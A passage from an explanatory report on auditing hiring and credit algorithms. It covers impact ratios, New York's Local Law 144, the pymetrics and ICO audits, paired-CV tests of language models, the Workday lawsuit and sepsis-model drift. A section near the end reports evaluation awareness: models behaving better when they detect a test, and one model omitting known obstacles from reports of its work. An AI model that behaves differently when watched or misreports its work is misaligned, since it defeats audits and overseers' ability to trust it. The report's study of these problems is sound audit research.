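The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the employer interviews the top half of applicants, the ratio is 0.85. It falls to 0.79 for the top 30 percent and 0.70 for the top 10 percent. An auditor should therefore use the employer's planned cut-off.

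A tool can have good ratios by sex and by race but still disadvantage a combination of the two. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool selects 20 Black women, 40 Black men, 40 white women and 30 white men. The ratio is 0.86 both by sex and by race, but Black women are selected at half the rate of Black men and white women.

The ratio also does not measure validity, meaning whether the tool selects people who can do the job. A lottery with enough applicants would score close to 1, but it would not help an employer find a good accountant. The calculation omits people the job advertisement never reached. It is also hard to apply to disability, because employers rarely have the data and disabilities vary widely. A tool that analyses speech might work well for wheelchair users and badly for people who stammer, and a single ratio for disabled applicants would average the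 two groups' results.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), and can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

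The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. If the tool produces scores, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In the bell-curve example, the published ratio would be 0.85 even if the employer interviewed only the top 10 percent, where the ratio is 0.70.

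An employer that has never used the tool can rely on other employers' data, and an auditor who lacks enough real data can use test data. This allows an audit before first use, but the results may not hold for the employer's own applicants. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, raise concerns about the choice of metrics, the reliability of the data and which groups the audits include. They work for a company that sells software for these audits, so they know the practical problems but also have a commercial interest.

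*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside the CV can decide that its tool is outside the law, even if the recruiters nearly always follow the score. Under the AI Act, by contrast, adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's risk class.

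In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers without a report had not necessarily broken the law, since they may not have used such a tool or may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Outsiders can't tell whether these employers complied, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.80. The tools may have treated groups that equally, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

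Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit and had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a study with Cornell University and the Data & Society institute, concludes that most applicants can't realistically find these reports or benefit from them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The department had particular trouble when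 employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025). Applicants can't expose these cases through complaints if they don't know that software screened them.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Other states have concentrated on employers' liability. Amendments to Illinois law, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require notices (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills reports in the same article on Workday.

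Few of New York's audits became public, so its experience mainly shows how the law's scope and enforcement worked. The AI Act makes it harder for providers to go unnoticed, because even those that claim the exemption for minor tasks must register their systems.

### The audit of pymetrics

In the summer of 2020, researchers at Northeastern University did a more thorough audit of the screening software made by pymetrics, an American start-up. An employer asks its successful staff to play 12 short computer games, and pymetrics trains a model to recognise how they play. Job applicants then play the same games, and the model recommends those who play like the successful staff.

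Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on more than 10,000 earlier players who have volunteered their sex and ethnicity. The company claimed that every model it released had an impact ratio of at least 0.80 at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, agreed with pymetrics to investigate five questions:

- Does the code calculate the four-fifths test correctly?
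- Do the models use sex or ethnicity as an input?
- Could an employer get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated training data?
- Do the company's procedures stop its own staff from releasing a biased model, by mistake or on purpose?
- Could the way the company prepares the data make the test misleading?

The auditors received the source code, internal manuals and the working files of seven completed projects, including all the data for one of them. They also watched a data scientist train and release a model. They kept their planned tests secret from the company.

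pymetrics passed. The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models did not use sex or ethnicity as inputs. The auditors invented manipulated training data but could not get a biased model past the checks.

The auditors found that nothing in pymetrics' software prevented a data scientist from uploading a model without testing it. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. Someone who could only play the games and see the scores would not have known about this weakness.

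To answer the question about data preparation, the auditors tested how pymetrics handles missing values. When a player skips part of a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some ethnic groups had more missing values than others, and that groups often played differently, so the median might suit some players better than others. They recalculated the ratios after filling the gaps by other methods, and the results barely changed. The model they examined passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, but this gives little assurance to an employer that interviews only the top 5 percent.

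The agreement also excluded important questions from the audit. The auditors could not challenge the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black women, and they did not investigate whether the games predict performance at work. They also could not fully establish whether the earlier players resembled the people who would apply for a particular job.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) uses the pymetrics audit as its main example of conflicted research. The company paid for the audit and agreed its limits, and four of the audit paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. Young and colleagues compare this with medicine, where research funded by drug companies tends to favour the sponsor.

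The auditors had anticipated some of this criticism. They took the money as a grant to their university, paid before they delivered their findings. They could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix a problem, and they put the contract and budget online. According to the paper, the company's staff did not materially write or alter the methods or results. These are good safeguards for the answers to the five questions but not for the choice of questions, where the criticism is therefore strongest.

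The pymetrics audit still compares well with another from the same period. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes how HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its assessments. ORCAA read the assessment's documentation and talked to staff and outside groups, but did not analyse HireVue's data or models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release. Both companies could tell customers that an outsider had audited them, but only pymetrics had let its auditor test its code.

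### The UK regulator's audits

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited providers of recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. The companies took part voluntarily. The auditors read policies, design documents and specifications and interviewed staff, but did not list running the tools among their methods. The audits did not cover generative AI or biometric data analysis. The report, *AI tools in recruitment* (ICO, 2024), does not name the companies.

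Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others collected far more data than they needed, or combined information from millions of profiles on job sites and social media without the candidates' knowledge. One company promised to delete profiles after a year but restarted the year at every update, so it kept most of them indefinitely. Another provider did not formally test its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random".

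Many providers tested for bias, often with the four-fifths rule, but several guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, typically from their names. The ICO found that such guesses are not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively, and that providers often processed them without a lawful basis.

Wrong guesses about applicants' race can make a biased tool look fair. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white people apply, and a tool selects 20 percent of the Black applicants and 30 percent of the white ones. The true ratio of the selection rates is 0.67. If the software that guesses race assigns 30 percent of each group to the other at random, the selection rate is 23 percent for people labeled Black and 27 percent for those labeled white. The measured ratio is then 0.85, and the tool passes. The Upstart monitor relied on estimates of applicants' race, which could have hidden part of a gap in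 the same way. The ICO recommends an optional survey after the recruitment process, although people who decline to answer may differ from those who respond.

In one case study, a company that searches a large database for candidates had not tested its search tool for bias internally. An outside organisation had tested it, but only with artificial data. The company also guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity and let recruiters filter by those guesses. An employer that asked only whether an outsider had tested the tool for bias would have been told, truthfully, that one had, but would not have learned about the artificial data or the filters.

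The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97 percent in full and the rest in part. The ICO later followed up with the companies that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had started work on the recommendations. The report doesn't measure whether any tool became fairer as a result.

### Controlled tests of language models

Many newer tools use a language model to read CVs. Researchers can test such a model by giving it the same CV under different names. Since everything else is identical, a consistent difference in the scores must come from the name. This is an old method that economists developed by sending employers matched applications from invented people.

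In a 2024 experiment, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so a program can measure how well a CV matches a job description. They combined more than 500 CVs with more than 500 job descriptions and varied the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the comparisons and women's names in 11 percent. These percentages measure how often a group came out ahead, not the size of its advantage.

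Audits of chat models have found a different pattern. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* used real applications for teaching jobs in an American school district and found moderate disparities that slightly favoured women and candidates who were not white. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Women received higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but Black men received lower scores. At a given cut-off score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

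In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found larger gaps when they made the task more realistic by adding details such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer prevented the gaps.

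These models are all out of date, and the direction of the bias varied between experiments, so an employer can't use the results to predict which way its current tool is biased. The results do show that an auditor should test the complete tool with the provider's real instructions, and repeat the test when the model or the instructions change.

Controlled tests using paired CVs can detect differences in selection rates that are too small to fail an impact-ratio test. If a tool selects 20 percent of one group and 23 percent of another, the ratio is 0.87, which is above the usual threshold of 0.8. An auditor using real applications would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, whereas a program can produce thousands of CV pairs in a day.

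A controlled test that changes only the name misses bias that depends on the rest of the CV. Suppose a tool marks applicants down for career breaks. A woman and a man with identical CVs would get the same score, but more women would lose points because more of them have taken time off to care for children. The impact ratio on real applications would show this difference.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over recruitment software shows how hard it can be to investigate a tool afterwards. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated against applicants. Workday supplies the software, and employers use it to process applications. One feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to a May 2025 court order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

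In that order, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age discrimination claim. Mobley only had to meet a "low bar" at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). On 22 June 2026, the judge also let claims under California law proceed (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). American Bazaar reports that she rejected Workday's argument that the state's discrimination law didn't protect people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere.

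More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break it up and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of these people there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It also says that the employers made the decisions, and that each employer chose which features to switch on.

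Workday adds that applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that didn't. This supports its point that a rejection alone doesn't show that the AI was involved, but it is poor evidence that the software is fair, because people who were hired have little reason to join such a lawsuit.

According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged doesn't include it. Without ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have provided one either.

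The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Checks before deployment could have made some of these disputes easier to settle. A log like the one in the earlier CV example would show which applicants the software scored and what the recruiter saw. A controlled test could have compared CVs that differed only in graduation year, without using any real applicant's age.

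### What each kind of audit can detect

| Audit | What the auditor needs | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratios, as in New York | Outcomes, with applicants' sex and ethnicity | Unequal selection, whatever the reason | The reason, and gaps for groups that nobody recorded |
| Review of code and data, as at pymetrics | Source code, data and cooperative staff | Faulty bias tests and ways around them | Problems outside the agreed questions |
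| Review of documents and interviews, as by the ICO | Records and staff | Unlawful use of data, guessed characteristics, missing tests | Bias that the provider has not measured |
| Controlled tests with altered CVs | The ability to run the tool | Reactions to a name, a date or another single detail | Bias through real differences between groups' CVs |
| Lawsuit, as against Workday | Evidence that the parties must disclose | Harm to actual applicants | Anything that the companies did not record |

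An employer about to buy a CV-screening tool could combine several of these methods. It could run controlled tests first, then apply the tool to last year's applications and calculate the ratios at its own cut-off. The code and documents would help explain any gap.

The employer would still need to test validity separately. It could have the tool score applicants for several months without showing recruiters the scores, then compare the scores of the people it hired with their later job performance. This test would still leave out rejected applicants, but the tool would not have influenced who was rejected.

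## What can an audit before deployment miss?

An audit before release examines one version of a system, tested on particular people for a stated purpose. Its findings can stop being true if the system assesses different people, if the deployer uses it for another purpose, if staff rely on it differently than in tests, or if someone updates the model. The best-measured case comes from hospitals, which soon find out whether a prediction was right.

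### When the population changes

The scoring system in the earlier example misjudges 5 percent of salaried applicants and 30 percent of self-employed ones, so its overall error rate is 7.5 percent when one applicant in ten is self-employed. If the bank starts advertising to freelancers and the self-employed share rises to a quarter, the error rate rises to 11.25 percent, even though the model is unchanged.

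A system may also perform worse when it moves to a new site. The American software company Epic sells hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would achieve 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis.

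Results at other hospitals differed from Michigan's. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside validations of this version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Part of the variation may come from how each study defined sepsis, but a hospital still could not have relied on Epic's figure.

The patient population can also change at the same site. In a second 2021 study, Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts at 24 US hospitals as COVID-19 arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Some of these alerts may have been justified, since COVID-19 patients were often very ill, but staff had more alerts to check.

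Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues want systems to detect when conditions have changed so much that their training data is no longer trustworthy. Lenders already use a simple measure of change, the population stability index:

*index = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)*

Here *eᵢ* is the share of applicants in group *i* at the time of the audit, and *aᵢ* is the share now. The index is 0 if the mix of applicants hasn't changed. For the freelancers above it is about 0.16, and lenders often treat anything over 0.1 as a reason to look more closely. The bank can calculate the index within weeks, without waiting for defaults. But the index would not change if a recession made more applicants default while the mix stayed the same.

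### When the purpose or the users change

COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether offenders will commit new crimes, has been used for a purpose it was not designed for. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider its scores at sentencing, but required a warning that the program was meant for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and was not developed for sentencing. The court did not measure how much worse the scores were for the new purpose, and there may be no good figure for this. An employer could similarly use a tool that ranks job applicants to choose which staff to dismiss. An audit of how the tool ranks applicants would not have tested how well it chooses staff for dismissal.

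Changes in how people rely on a system are harder to see than changes to its software. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed their practice markedly at first, then gradually returned towards their old habits over the next few years. A trial in the first months would have overestimated the score's lasting effect.

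Staff may also learn to ignore a system that is often wrong. At Michigan, only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the newer version of Epic's model still has a high alert burden and recommends that hospitals find ways to silence some alerts.

A bank can track how often loan officers override the system, but a fall from 10 percent to 2 percent could mean either that the model has improved or that the officers have stopped checking. It would help if the bank added a few invented applications with wrong scores to the queue every month to see whether officers catch them.

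### When someone updates the model

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 1 as a formula with fixed weights and version 2 as a combination of many decision trees, trained on each hospital's own data. A hospital that had carefully validated version 1 therefore knew little about version 2, and two hospitals that both run version 2 have different models. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 hospital stays, so the update was probably an improvement, but each hospital still has to check its own model.

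Providers that build on general-purpose models may have only weeks between updates. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*) and published safety results for an updated version on 7 October (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). A recruitment company that had tested a tool built on one of these models in September would have to check whether the tool was still running the same model.

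Safeguards around a model can change too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several configurations of the same model. An early one, with some safeguards switched off, rarely refused a class of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. An audit report should therefore identify the configuration as well as the model.

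### Models that recognise a test

Some language models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when a task looks like a test, an audit will overestimate how well it behaves in use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, reports more signs of this in that model than in GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. The new model scored about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time. That is plausible, but it depends on whether and how much recognising a test improves the score.

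According to the September system card, OpenAI had Apollo Research test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. The model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At GPT-6 Astra's highest effort setting, the figure was 51 percent. Apollo Research, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

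OpenAI also tried a more realistic test. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company and had GPT-6 Astra produce the final step of each one. The model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra had 53 percent fewer serious problems than its predecessor, and 57 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on the models' stated awareness of a test, but it could still depend on unstated awareness.

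Believing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment where nothing matters.

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in its text. For Claude Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic published little on whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, an objection raised in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

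*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in its task in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a sentence at the start said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version (57 and 53 percent). The experiment took a couple of days and tested one added sentence in one environment, so the result is tentative.

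None of these tests involved credit or hiring, so they don't show that a recruitment tool would display less bias in an audit than in use. But a thousand CVs that are identical except for the names are easy to recognise as a test. As noted earlier, language models showed larger gaps between groups when researchers made a hiring task more realistic. This may have happened because the task looked less like a test, but the added details could also have changed the answers for other reasons.

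An auditor can borrow peralice's method by running the same CVs with and without a sentence announcing a bias test. If the gap in interview rates between groups is one percentage point with the sentence and six without it, the tool is responding to being tested, and the auditor should not rely on the lower figure. Equal gaps don't rule this out, because the tool may have recognised the test both times. Real past applications, in the format the tool normally receives, are a better test than invented ones, and the auditor should compare the results with those from live applications after release.

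### What the AI Act requires after release

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of this data has to come from deployers. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, may never see whom its customers hire. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an auditor can examine it before release. A plan that only promises to "monitor fairness" doesn't commit the provider to any specific action. A better plan would commit the provider to investigating within a week and telling its customers if the gap in selection rates between groups exceeds five percentage points over 1,000 applications.

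Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but less time for deaths and widespread breaches. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority.

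The deadline helps only if somebody notices the harm. People investigate a patient's death, but a tool that ranks older applicants slightly too low produces no single event to investigate. Someone would have to compare hundreds of decisions to see the harm, and the company may not have recorded the applicants' ages.

An authority can also act against a system that passed its assessment. Under Article 82 in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, if a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. If the authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about an underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. This could help when a supplier's update has changed a recruitment tool and the tool's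 provider doesn't know how.

### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), updates to a system that keeps learning after release need no new assessment if the provider planned and documented them for the initial assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices, in which the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test them and their risks.

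A lender's plan might allow monthly retraining on new loans but no new inputs. Before each update, the lender would test the new model on recent applications and keep the old version if the new one failed.

An auditor should also insist that the plan require the lender to compare every update with the version originally assessed. Suppose the plan says only that no update may widen the gap in approval rates between women and men by more than half a percentage point compared with the previous version. Twelve updates could each pass and together widen the gap from three points to nine.

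### What continuous auditing requires

Some researchers want to replace occasional audits with automatic checks that run all the time, as some companies already do in finance. Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, argue that most AI audits are manual, laborious and done once, because the tools don't work together. They drew up technical requirements from two projects, a federal agency's system for extracting information from environmental permits and a platform for sharing health data:

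- Someone has to decide which records each audit question needs, from development through to use.
- The collection tools must cope with different programming languages and file formats, and with different levels of detail.
- Software must collect and combine the records automatically.
- Auditors without technical training need ready-made queries, while others must be able to write their own.

At the permit agency, for example, an auditor could ask how the system's average confidence for each type of information had changed over time. Waltersdorfer and colleagues knew of no set of tools that met all the requirements. Common software for managing models could collect much of the information but could not choose which records to collect. Their own prototype implemented only part of the design.

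Even with better tools, the provider would have to decide what to do with the results. If a program checks 50 measures every week and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it will raise about 26 false alarms a year. Staff could start to ignore them, as they might with sepsis alerts. The provider also needs someone with the authority to suspend the system, and an outside auditor has to be able to verify that the provider hasn't changed the checks.

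### Should effort move from release checks to monitoring?

The cases above seem to favour monitoring. Epic's own figures did not predict what happened at Michigan, and no test before 2020 could have included COVID-19 patients. If language models recognise tests, evidence from real use becomes even more valuable. A regulator with a fixed budget could reasonably question spending most of it on an audit before deployment, when the result may be out of date within months.

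But hospitals are unusually well suited to monitoring. Doctors at Michigan found out which patients had sepsis whether or not the model had raised an alert, so Wong and colleagues could count the cases it missed. Lenders and employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done, so monitoring in credit and hiring lacks the data needed to identify wrongful refusals.

Monitoring after deployment can also be slow. Suppose an update raises one group's refusal rate from 30 to 35 percent. A bank would need about 530 applications from that group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. At 100 applications a month, that would take more than five months. In that time, the bank would turn away about 27 people it would have accepted before the update. It could invite them to reapply, but some would have lost the home they wanted to buy. An employer usually can't offer a rejected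 applicant a job that someone else has taken.

Companies can reduce these problems, but the methods have drawbacks. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its pass mark to see how many repay, accepting some extra losses. An employer with one vacancy has no comparable option. Either could first use a new system on a small share of applications, so that a mistake affects fewer people, but the mistake would also take longer to detect.

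More monitoring makes sense for problems that depend on conditions after release, such as a recession, a supplier's update or tired staff. But an auditor can find a discriminatory rule or a faulty document reader before anyone has applied, and monitoring is a poor substitute for that check. Monitoring also needs the earlier audit as a baseline. If a bank discovers a nine-point gap in approval rates after six months, it can't tell whether something has gone wrong since release unless it knows the initial gap.
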